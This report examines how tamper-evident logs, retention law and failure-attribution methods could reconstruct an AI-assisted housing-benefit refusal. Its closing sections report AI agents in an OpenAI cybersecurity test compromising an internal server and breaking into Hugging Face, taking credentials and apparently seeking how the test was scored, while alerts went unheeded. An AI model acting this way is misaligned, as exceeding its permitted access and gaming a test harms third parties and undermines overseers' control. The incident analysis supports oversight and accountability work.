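An auditor who kept Monday's root needs only h56 to check this. If the office had changed entry 3 overnight, it could not feasibly find a value of h56 that, hashed with Monday's root, would give Tuesday's. When the old log ends at a less convenient point, the proof needs more hashes, but for a log of *n* entries never more than log<sub>2</sub> *n*, rounded up, plus one. For 1,048,576 entries that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

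The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) explains that the logs allow a website's owner to discover a false certificate, but do not prevent a company from issuing one. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. If the log later cannot prove that it contains the certificate, the timestamp is evidence that the log was not run correctly. The housing office could similarly give each applicant a signed receipt for the record of the decision in their case.

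These proofs do not help if the office keeps two logs and shows one to the applicant and the other to the appeal body, because each would see a log that only grows. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The specification, which is still experimental, leaves the remedy to other work.

Crosby and Wallach propose that everyone who adds an event immediately pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors, who can then compare the checkpoints they receive. In a single, unaltered log, any two checkpoints for the same number of entries are identical. The office could print the current root and entry count on every decision letter. The root, a 32-byte hash written as 64 characters, fits on one line. If the root on the applicant's letter did not match the log that the appeal body received, the office would have to explain the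 discrepancy.

Somebody also has to examine the log, because tampering will otherwise go undiscovered, as Crosby and Wallach observe. Their design assumes at least one incorruptible auditor. Website owners have an obvious interest in finding false certificates, but housing applicants have little reason to watch a log before anyone has refused them. An outside auditor would therefore have to save a root every week or so and ask the office for a proof.

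### The SCITT standards

The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) working group is developing standards for logs of this kind. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design. A company signs a statement about a product, and a "transparency service" enters it in a verifiable log and returns a receipt. Agent B's supplier could register each version of the agent's instructions, so that it could not later swap the March version for a clearer one.

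The work was partly finished in late November 2026, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Architecture, RFC 9943 | Published in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard |
| Interface for using a transparency service | With the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication |
| One format for receipts | Due before the IETF's steering group on 17 December |
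| Another format for receipts | First draft from the working group, dated 21 November |

The page also lists 39 related drafts, well over a dozen of which concern AI agents, with names such as "Open Action Record" and "Agent Execution Evidence". Several seem to cover much the same material. None is a working-group document, and one has already been discontinued by its author. An office could build on the published architecture, but the IETF has not yet agreed on a format for recording what an agent did.

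### Protected logs for AI systems

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library to accompany *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. It keeps a hash-chained log in a file, where each line records one event with a time, identifiers, and a SHA-256 hash computed from the event and the previous entry's hash. The first entry uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A checking function recalculates the chain and reports how many events it checked and where it found the first mismatch.

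People can use a separate tool to enter approvals and exceptions in the same log. In the housing case, the same chain could then show that the model was replaced in month three and who approved it. But the component for running models stores hashes of requests and replies, with at most a short preview, so the office would need another copy of the text to find out which month agent B queried.

The library is a proof of concept that demonstrates only the chain and leaves signatures and outside timestamps as options for stronger systems. Without an outside checkpoint, the chain's owner can rebuild it or remove the last entries, so Ojewale and colleagues overstate its protection when they write that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Nian and colleagues also object that the design follows a model from training to deployment and does not record the events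 that matter for agents, such as tool calls, retries and handovers.

Nian and colleagues present Aegis as evidence that protected records for agents are practical. Aegis checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It records the call, the result and its own decision in a log that is hash-chained and signed, which puts it at level 3 of their scale.

The delay of 8.3 milliseconds mentioned earlier is the median for 1,000 consecutive calls. For 95% of calls the delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds, and for 99% at most 23.1. These times include extracting the contents of the call, sending them to the checking service and back, classifying them and applying the rules, so a protected log alone might well add less delay. The calls were made one after another, so the results are weak evidence of the delay on a server that handles many agents at once.

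In the same evaluation, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and gave false alarms for six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of authors overlap and say that independent replication would strengthen their case. Aegis records only part of the delegation chain, so in the housing case an appeal body might find a well-protected entry for agent B's query and still not learn on whose authority agent B made it.

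### When a protected entry is wrong

Integrity checks cover an entry only once it is written. If agent B's software wrongly recorded "income for the relevant month: €1,900", even the best log would preserve the mistake. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious participant can insert garbage. Their method guarantees only that nobody can later hide or change it without detection.

Signatures may make a false entry more persuasive to a reader who takes "verified" to mean "correct". To check whether the entry is correct, the appeal body needs evidence from another source, such as the applicant's payslip or the payroll database's own record of which month's data it returned.

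### A recorder outside the agent

An unbroken chain also does not prove that the software recorded every event. Gaps can arise because agents often write their own logs, so a fault in an agent can damage both its work and the record of that work. Halo-record partly shares this weakness because it runs inside the agent's program. This makes it easy to install, but a recorder that the agent cannot write to would be more independent.

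The office could put such a recorder between the agents and their tools, as Aegis does, or in the operating system. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a different system, also called AEGIS, for agents on supercomputers. This system places a probe in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to call whenever they open a file or a network connection. A central verifier keeps the log. The probe can record these calls even if the agent's developers forgot to add logging.

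A probe at that depth records a lot of activity but may not capture what the activity meant. It could show that agent B connected to the payroll database at 10:02:14, but if the connection was encrypted, it probably couldn't show which month agent B requested. The office would still need a record from the tool gateway or the database.

Whoever controls the computer can also interfere with the recorder. The basic design in *Right to History*, which likewise places the recorder beneath the agent, protects against an untrusted agent but not against somebody with full control of the machine. Running the recorder in a protected area of the processor would extend the protection, but the user would then have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

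### Sequence numbers

A recorder can number events in sequence before sending them to storage. If the storage contains events 17, 18 and 20, then event 19 is missing, even if every stored entry has a valid signature. Each source needs its own series, because otherwise a gap would not show whether the missing event came from agent A or agent B. *AIREP* includes the number in the protected part of the entry, so nobody can renumber the events unnoticed.

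A gap in the event numbers shows that an event disappeared after the recorder numbered it. An event that never reached the recorder has no number, so it leaves no gap. If the last event, number 20, disappears, the series ends at 19, which looks normal unless a witness has stored the higher count.

### Comparing records with the other party

Agent B's query also reached the payroll database, whose operator has its own reasons to keep a log. If the database recorded 1,000 queries from agent B in March and the supplier's log contains only 998 of them, comparing the logs shows which two are missing. The comparison can also reveal queries missing from the database's log. Both logs need a common identifier for each query, such as the number of the token that agent B presented.

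The two organisations should use different recording software, because a shared fault could drop the same event from both logs. For a routine comparison, they only need to exchange lists of identifiers, which are enough to find a missing query. They can look at the personal data only when the lists do not match.

Schneier and Kelsey also link the logs of different computers. Two computers exchange their current hashes, and each enters the other's hash in its own log. If the office and the supplier did this with every request, the supplier could not rewrite the January query without contradicting a hash already in the office's log. To hide the change, the supplier would need the office's help, which the office would be unlikely to give during a dispute over who caused the error.

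Some events involve no other party. When the caseworker opened the recommendation but not the payroll reply, only the office's software recorded this. The appeal body can check that entry against an early checkpoint, but it has no second log to compare it with.

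## Legal duties to keep records, and limits on keeping and reading them

Protecting a log against tampering doesn't help an applicant if the office deletes it before they appeal. The law sets minimum periods for keeping some records, but it also requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need and limits who may read the records they keep.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, which probably include the housing office's agents. Some duties fall on the provider, usually the supplier, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

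The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

Article 12 contains no general list of fields to record. The office could argue that it cannot monitor an income check without knowing which month's data the agent read. The supplier could reply that the time of the query and the word "success" are enough.

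The Act is more exact about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a camera image with a police database. Logging for these systems must include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

No equivalent list exists for benefits. Such a list would have required the office to record the caseworker's name and the payroll entry behind the refusal.

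*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures arise in delegation and human oversight. Recording delegation and oversight would be good practice for the housing office, but it is doubtful that the law requires it. The legislators required logs to identify the human reviewers only for biometric identification, which suggests they chose not to require this elsewhere.

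Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that Article 13 requires the provider to document how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. That documentation could warn the office that "success" in the logs means only that a query ran.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", of at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. An office that deletes all its logs after six months may therefore still be in breach if people can appeal later. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an appeal body might be able to find out how the provider designed agent B long after the logs of what agent B did have been deleted.

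The words "under their control" also leave gaps. If agent B counts as high-risk and runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier has to keep that log. The supplier might argue that agent B only performs a narrow preparatory task, which can exempt a system. The payroll database is not an AI system, so its operator has no duty under these articles. A company that only supplies a general-purpose model does not become the provider of the benefits system. If the office built agent A itself on a rented model, it would probably have the duties of both provider and deployer.

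Article 12 does not require tamper-proof logs. A Help Net Security article, whose author is developing a signing tool, argues that a log has no value as evidence if somebody could have altered it undetected, and that any system following its principles for signing entries would satisfy the aim of Article 12. Both claims go too far. Courts regularly consider ordinary business records and decide how much weight to give them, and a signed log could still omit the month.

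### When the rules begin

The logging duties were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including decisions on benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

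If a supplier lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying AI model, as the housing office did in month three, might count as a significant change. The original Act also set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities.

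### Two unfinished standards

Engineers will probably rely less on Article 12 than on the technical standards that explain how to meet it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and that the European standard prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. CEN's entry for the European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists an expected publication date of 30 May 2027. A company that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the law's requirements, but only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

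The earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), was open for a vote until February 2026. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the draft called for records of routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. For errors, it included retries, fallbacks and escalation to a person, which ordinary traces often lose. It did not prescribe a single data format, so two compliant logs could still be hard to combine.

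The European draft makes the retention period for logs depend on the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm. This is more sensible than a fixed period, because the full effects of a refused benefit that leads to an eviction may take more than six months to appear. The draft also counts an expected change that did not happen as an event, which could include a second approval that nobody gave.

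But the draft defines traceability for Article 12 by what a regulator or provider needs. The logs should allow them to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Agent B could pass both tests even if it read January's income. The definition does not mention applicants, who need to know whether the decision was right.

### Record-keeping rules elsewhere

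Other laws set longer periods, and some describe the records more precisely:

| Rules | Who keeps the records | What they keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | An appropriate period, at least six months |
| California's employment rules | Employers | Data that automated decision systems used or produced, and personnel records | Four years |
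| US securities rule 17a-4 | Brokers and dealers | Trades, orders and business messages, among other records | Three or six years for most |
| EU rules on high-frequency trading | Investment firms | Every order in time sequence, including cancellations | Five years |

California's rules took effect in October 2025. They require employers to keep records for longer than the three years workers generally have to file a discrimination complaint with the state. Once an employer knows of a complaint, it has to keep the relevant records until the case is over. A similar approach for housing benefit would base the retention period on the time allowed for appeals.

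The American securities rule would probably cover messages to clients that an AI agent writes for a broker, although it was not written for AI. It also addresses altering records, which Article 12 does not. Firms can use storage that prevents changes or, under an amendment adopted in 2022, a system whose audit trail lets them recreate the original record after a change.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is more directly about agents, but it is voluntary and so creates no legal duty to keep logs. In a report written after a conference in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents. They also note that ways to govern agents are only beginning to emerge.

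### Why an office cannot keep everything

A full copy of agent A's prompt might contain the applicant's income, rent arrears, illnesses and children's names. Under the GDPR, the office may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as necessary. The 2026 amendment confirms that EU data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, so the duty to keep logs does not allow an office to record whatever might be useful.

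Despite the right to erasure, an office can refuse to delete data that the law requires it to keep or that it needs for legal claims. Deciding what to keep is harder once the legal minimum period has passed and nobody has complained. Keeping every log for ten years in case someone does would be hard to justify, but the office can reasonably keep the records an appeal would require until the deadline for appeals has passed.

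The office can also record less in the first place. To check the income query, an appeal body needs the month and the amount, not the name of the applicant's employer or every earlier payslip. The office might store the full text only for refusals, though approvals can also be wrong, for instance by paying the applicant too little. Any such selection protects some people's privacy but leaves out evidence that others may need.

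The GDPR can also support keeping records. If the office no longer needs the data but the applicant needs them for a legal claim, Article 18 lets the applicant demand that the office restrict use of the data instead of deleting them. The applicant has to know that the log exists and ask before the office deletes it.

### Deleting data from a log that nobody can edit

Deleting an applicant's name from a hash chain changes the entry and breaks the chain. The office can avoid this by storing personal data outside the chain and encrypting them:

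1. The software encrypts the details with a key that it uses for one application only.
2. It stores the encrypted text in a separate database.
3. It adds an entry to the chain with the time, the action, a random reference number and a hash of the encrypted text.
4. When the retention period ends, the office destroys the key and deletes the encrypted text. It records the destruction in the log.

The entry for the payroll reply might look like this:

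```
time:           20 March 2026, 10:02:15
action:         payroll reply received
content:        record 90213
content hash:   61c8
previous hash:  5d21
```

After the key is gone, an auditor can still check that nobody altered or removed the entry, but can no longer read which month the reply was about. The reference number should be random because nobody could later delete an applicant number from the chain.

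Destroying a key works only if no backup holds a copy of the key, and it does not remove the same text quoted elsewhere, such as in a caseworker's email. France's data protection authority said in 2018, writing about blockchains, that such methods could come close to erasure but left open whether they were fully equivalent. Deleting the encrypted text as well is legally safer, because a future weakness in the encryption would then matter less.

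The method could also help an office get rid of embarrassing evidence, because destroying one key is quicker than altering a log. The office should require two people to approve any destruction before the scheduled date, and have the system block it while a complaint is open.

### Why a hash can be personal data

Hashing personal data does not necessarily make them anonymous. Suppose the log contains the hash of a nine-digit tax number. There are only a billion possible numbers, so a graphics card that computes ten billion hashes a second could try them all in a tenth of a second and find the one that matches. Even without recovering the number, someone could tell from a repeated hash that several entries concern the same person.

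A long random number prevents this guessing, as it does for a secret rule, and the office can destroy the number along with the encryption key. The hash in the design above covers encrypted text, so an outsider cannot simply test likely incomes against it.

Whether a hash is personal data can depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled that data under a code name can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the person, without being personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. The same hash could therefore be personal data for the housing office, which has the key to the file, but perhaps not for the timestamping service that receives it.

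### When a court stops the deletion

A lawsuit can override an organisation's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, wanted to search ChatGPT's output for copied passages. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, and objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

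In October the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty. OpenAI could resume normal deletion of data from 26 September 2025 onwards, except for accounts the publishers had identified. It still had to keep what it had already saved under the order. The dispute then moved to reading the logs, and in January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

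For months, OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted, even though those users had no part in the lawsuit. Business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data were not affected. An office that promises applicants deletion after a fixed period should tell them that a legal case may delay it, and its software must be able to suspend deletion for particular files. A preservation order cannot recover data that are already gone. If the supplier deleted the payroll log in September, the applicant's lawyer cannot obtain it in October.

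### Who can read the records

Several parties may have a legitimate reason to see the records of the refusal, but their access differs:

| Reader | What they can usually obtain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Housing office | Its own logs | It needs a contract to see its suppliers' logs |
| Model provider | Requests and replies on its servers | It may delete them within weeks |
| Regulator | Logs and documents it requests from companies | It has to decide to investigate |
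| Court or appeal body | Records it can order someone to produce | Its powers may not reach a foreign supplier |
| Applicant | Their own personal data and, in some cases, an explanation | They may not get the full log |

Model providers often keep records for much less time than an appeal takes. In 2025, when business software called OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default kept the inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for misuse. The office therefore has to save each request and reply itself. Its own copy is more important if the contract forbids the provider to store anything, though such a contract is better for the applicant's privacy.

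Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a regulator that gives reasons can obtain the logs under a provider's control. Deployers must also cooperate with regulators. Under the 2026 amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, must send their requests for documentation under the AI Act to the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly. An investigator with no legal powers depends on the terms a company agrees to, as the research organisation METR did when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

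The Act gives applicants no general right to read the logs. They can request a copy of their personal data under the GDPR, which should include the income figure and may include other parts of the log. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man asked a Finnish bank who had looked at his customer data. The EU Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why employees had consulted it. He could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then the employees' rights had to be taken into account. The housing applicant could probably learn when agent B consulted the payroll data, but might not learn caseworker 17's name.

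Suppliers may refuse to hand over instructions or logs, claiming that they contain trade secrets. Some of these records do, but that is not a good reason to withhold them from an appeal body that can examine them in private. The office should settle this in its contract with the supplier.

### Records that monitor employees

The log that shows the caseworker spent 40 seconds on an application also shows how quickly every other caseworker works. A manager could use it to rank them or set targets, much as Cigna used spreadsheets to track its doctors. Caseworkers who knew this might leave files open for several minutes to appear careful, or hurry through them to meet a target. Either way, the times would become worse evidence of how they reviewed applications.

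Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That notice does not cover how the employer will use individual review times. A sensible rule would limit their use to appeals, complaints and announced quality checks, and require a log entry whenever a manager views them.

### Records without the power to act

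In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that transparency may achieve little if people who learn about harmful conduct have no power to change it, and may leave them more cynical. The AI Act is open to this objection because an applicant for housing benefit can complain to a market surveillance authority, but that authority supervises AI systems and does not award the benefit. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of many duties, including these, but each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

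The objection is right that an applicant who can't read the log is at an immediate disadvantage, because the office can choose which parts to quote. But a duty to keep records can still be useful without a right to read them, because somebody may gain access later, through a lawsuit or a new law, if the records still exist. Cigna's spreadsheets, for example, became public evidence only once journalists obtained them.

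The law can also count missing records against whoever should have produced them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, allows a court to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, so it would not help someone who lost a benefit. A comparable rule for benefit appeals would give offices a strong reason to keep better logs, although it should excuse an office that deleted a record on schedule before it had reason to expect an appeal.

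### The appeal in month eight

Suppose the office and its supplier in the housing case had both made the AI Act's six-month minimum their normal period for keeping logs. This was already their policy when the office refused the application on 20 March 2026, although the Act's logging duties did not yet apply.

| Date | What happens to the records |
|---|---|
| 20 March | The agents, the caseworker's software and the payroll database log the refusal |
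| 19 April | The model provider deletes its copy after 30 days |
| 20 September | The office and agent B's supplier delete their logs after six months |
| October | The applicant appeals |

The refusal letter and the applicant's payslip survive, and the payroll database's log may too. If that log records the month, the appeal body can tell that agent B asked for January. It can no longer find out whether agent A specified a month, what agent B returned or what the caseworker saw. The hash chain may prove that the office removed the entries on schedule, but it doesn't show what they contained.

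In Britain, someone refused housing benefit normally has one month to appeal, but can ask to appeal late, up to 13 months after the decision. An office under that rule would need to keep its records for at least 13 months, and longer for any case still in progress. It should require agent B's supplier to do the same. The refusal letter could also give the date when the office will delete the log, so that an applicant considering an appeal can ask the office to keep it.

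## Reconstructing what happened from the records

Suppose instead that the housing office and agent B's supplier had kept every record until the appeal. The appeal body could then ask an investigator to reconstruct the refusal. Most of the answers would be in the records, but the investigator would have to work through them in a sensible order.

### From evidence to findings

1. Preserve the evidence. The investigator asks everyone who holds records to stop deleting them, starting with those that expire soonest, such as the model provider's copy. Each log needs a copy in its original format, a note of who made the copy and when, and a hash stored elsewhere.
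2. Align the clocks. The investigator corrects for any differences, using the messages that agents A and B both logged, and puts all the events on one timeline.
3. Establish the actions. For each action, the investigator looks for a second record that somebody else made, such as the payroll database's entry for agent B's query.
4. Link the actions to authority. Delegation identifiers and the office's register show who permitted each action and within what limits.
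5. Test the explanations. The investigator lists the rival explanations, works out which record would look different under each, and checks that record.
6. State what remains unknown, and whether more evidence could settle it.

Investigators leave explanations until late because favouring one early can influence what they look for. If they suspect from the start that the employer filed February's income late, they might read agent B's January query as confirmation and never check the filing date. If they start from agent A's stated reason, "income over the limit", they might never look at the month.

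In the housing case, the findings might look like this:

| Question | Best evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Which month did agent B read? | Agent B's log and the payroll database's log | January |
| Did agent A ask for a particular month? | Both agents' copies of the request | No |
| Was February's income available? | Filing date in the payroll database, 27 February | Yes, so late filing did not cause the error |
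| Did the caseworker see the month? | The office's record of the screen | Probably not |
| Why did agent B choose January? | Agent B's instructions, but no working copy of the old model | Unknown |

The last question matters more to the office than to the appeal body, which can decide the case without an answer.

### Testing investigators on known failures

In a real case, there is no known correct answer to check an investigator's conclusion against, so researchers collect failures whose causes experts have already agreed on. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The agents had been trying to answer practical questions with tools such as a web browser. Software had generated almost all the systems, but Magentic-One was a hand-built team of five specialised agents.

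For each failure, an investigator has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues define this error by asking what would have happened without it. For agent *i* acting at step *t*:

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if the run failed and correcting that action would have made it succeed, and 0 otherwise

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest counts as the decisive one. In the housing case, agent A could have prevented the refusal by naming February in its request, and agent B could have prevented it by choosing February. Agent A acted first, so its omission of the month would be the decisive error, if it counts as an error. The office's failure to specify the month could not be the decisive error, because it happened before the run began. This definition is reasonable for a developer who wants to know which step to repair, but an appeal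 body may have to divide responsibility between several parties.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion, so some of the reference labels are judgement calls.

Zhang and colleagues then had a language model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, investigate the same logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly narrowing it to the half that seemed to contain the error. The figures below are averages over both kinds of system, and over runs where the model had the correct answer to the original question and runs where it didn't.

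| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best results, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, came from different methods. Reading everything at once was best for identifying the agent but worse than guessing for identifying the step. For the generated systems, when the correct answer to the question was not provided, going one step at a time identified the agent in 26.0% of cases, compared with 29.1% for guessing. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that every method beat guessing at identifying the agent.

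The methods did worse on longer logs, and in Magentic-One's longest, of 93 to 130 steps, all three almost never found the exact step where the error occurred. However, reading the whole log at once came within five steps of the error in 43.1% of Magentic-One's failures, which could save a human investigator a lot of reading. Zhang and colleagues also tried reading the whole log to choose an agent and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised the share of error steps identified correctly for Magentic-One from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens instead of 88,000.

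The methods were more useful for finding patterns. All three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures overall. A housing office could use that finding to decide which agent to repair first, but an applicant needs the right answer about their own case.

The models in these tests are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer methods have also improved on these results. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert each step into numbers, and a much smaller model to find the step that stands out. It reports substantially better results on Who&When than methods that ask a language model to judge the log, at lower cost. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tracks how an error spreads from step to step, and identified the right step more often than the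 methods it was compared with. But every method in that comparison was still markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

Some of that difference is unavoidable. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so an investigator can name the right agent but choose the wrong step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents another set of failures, also gives credit for choosing a step close to the right one. This makes sense if a person will read the surrounding steps anyway.

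A newer collection, Who&When Pro, avoids the experts' disagreements because the cause of each of its 12,326 failures is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes how Liu and colleagues inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. However, an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

For now, an investigator can reasonably use such software to decide where to start reading, but should not blame an agent or its supplier based only on the software's output. The housing case has only a few steps, so a person could read them all.

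### When the logs are missing

Nian and colleagues report experiments on a harder problem, in which only the agents' final text survives. Their method, implicit execution tracing, has to be in place before the agents write anything. As each agent generates text, the software slightly shifts the agent's word choices according to a secret key. A reader would not notice, but an auditor with the keys can test each passage statistically and estimate which agent wrote it.

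The tests used teams of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, around a central agent or in a tree. The method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages in the final text, with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1. That order does not necessarily show which agents communicated with each other.

In a harsher test, the researchers removed all agent identifiers. Attribution to the right agent then fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while the comparison methods scored between 0% and 4.2%. With four to six agents, guessing would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result looks poor if the score is simply the share of correct names. The other methods' very low scores suggest a stricter measure, but even then most attributions were wrong.

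This method might help if the caseworker had pasted agent A's explanation into the refusal letter and the office had lost its logs. A long explanation could contain enough of the pattern to show that agent A wrote it, but "income over the limit" is probably too short. Neither text would reveal agent B's payroll query. Nian and colleagues say their method cannot check whether agents followed the rules or repair altered records, and they do not regard it as a substitute for logging. An office that rents its models would also need the provider to build the method into them.

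### How Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had records of what an unknown attacker had done to its systems, while OpenAI had its agents' records but did not know those records were connected to the break-in.

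According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence consisted of real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises others to choose and check such a model before they need one.

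Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups between 9 and 13 July. It includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. A log of only the successful actions would have been much shorter, but it would not have shown how the agents found a way in.

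These records were detailed enough to establish what the attacker did, but on 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model was responsible. The connection came four days later:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents in the cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal server and takes it offline |
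| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI points to the cybersecurity test, but not to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacts the company again |
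| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies the decisive moment as when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so. According to OpenAI's technical report, this was true of two of the credentials, which Hugging Face had replaced during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used. The companies could link their investigations through a few shared identifiers without exchanging complete logs.

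But identifiers help only if somebody compares them. The two companies had been in contact on 17 July, when OpenAI inquired as a possible victim. OpenAI had also investigated alerts in June and early July, and it concedes in hindsight that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It had evidence that its agents were behaving in unintended ways, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the communication between agents was.

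The action records also gave only weak evidence of motive. Hugging Face inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Investigators who could read the agents' chains of thought concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. A chain of thought can be misleading, but here investigators could compare more than a thousand with the agents' messages and actions.

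### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its records over six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack.

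The investigators started with far fewer transcripts. To measure how much was missing, they took a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writer of only three of them in the roughly 285 transcripts they had at the time. OpenAI later repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

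OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and a new sample gave these results:

| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

From this, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity. With a sample of 100, the first figure could still be as low as about 95%. The check could also miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face but never used the main place for exchanging messages, because OpenAI had selected the larger set by searching for agents that used that place, and the sample came from the same place.

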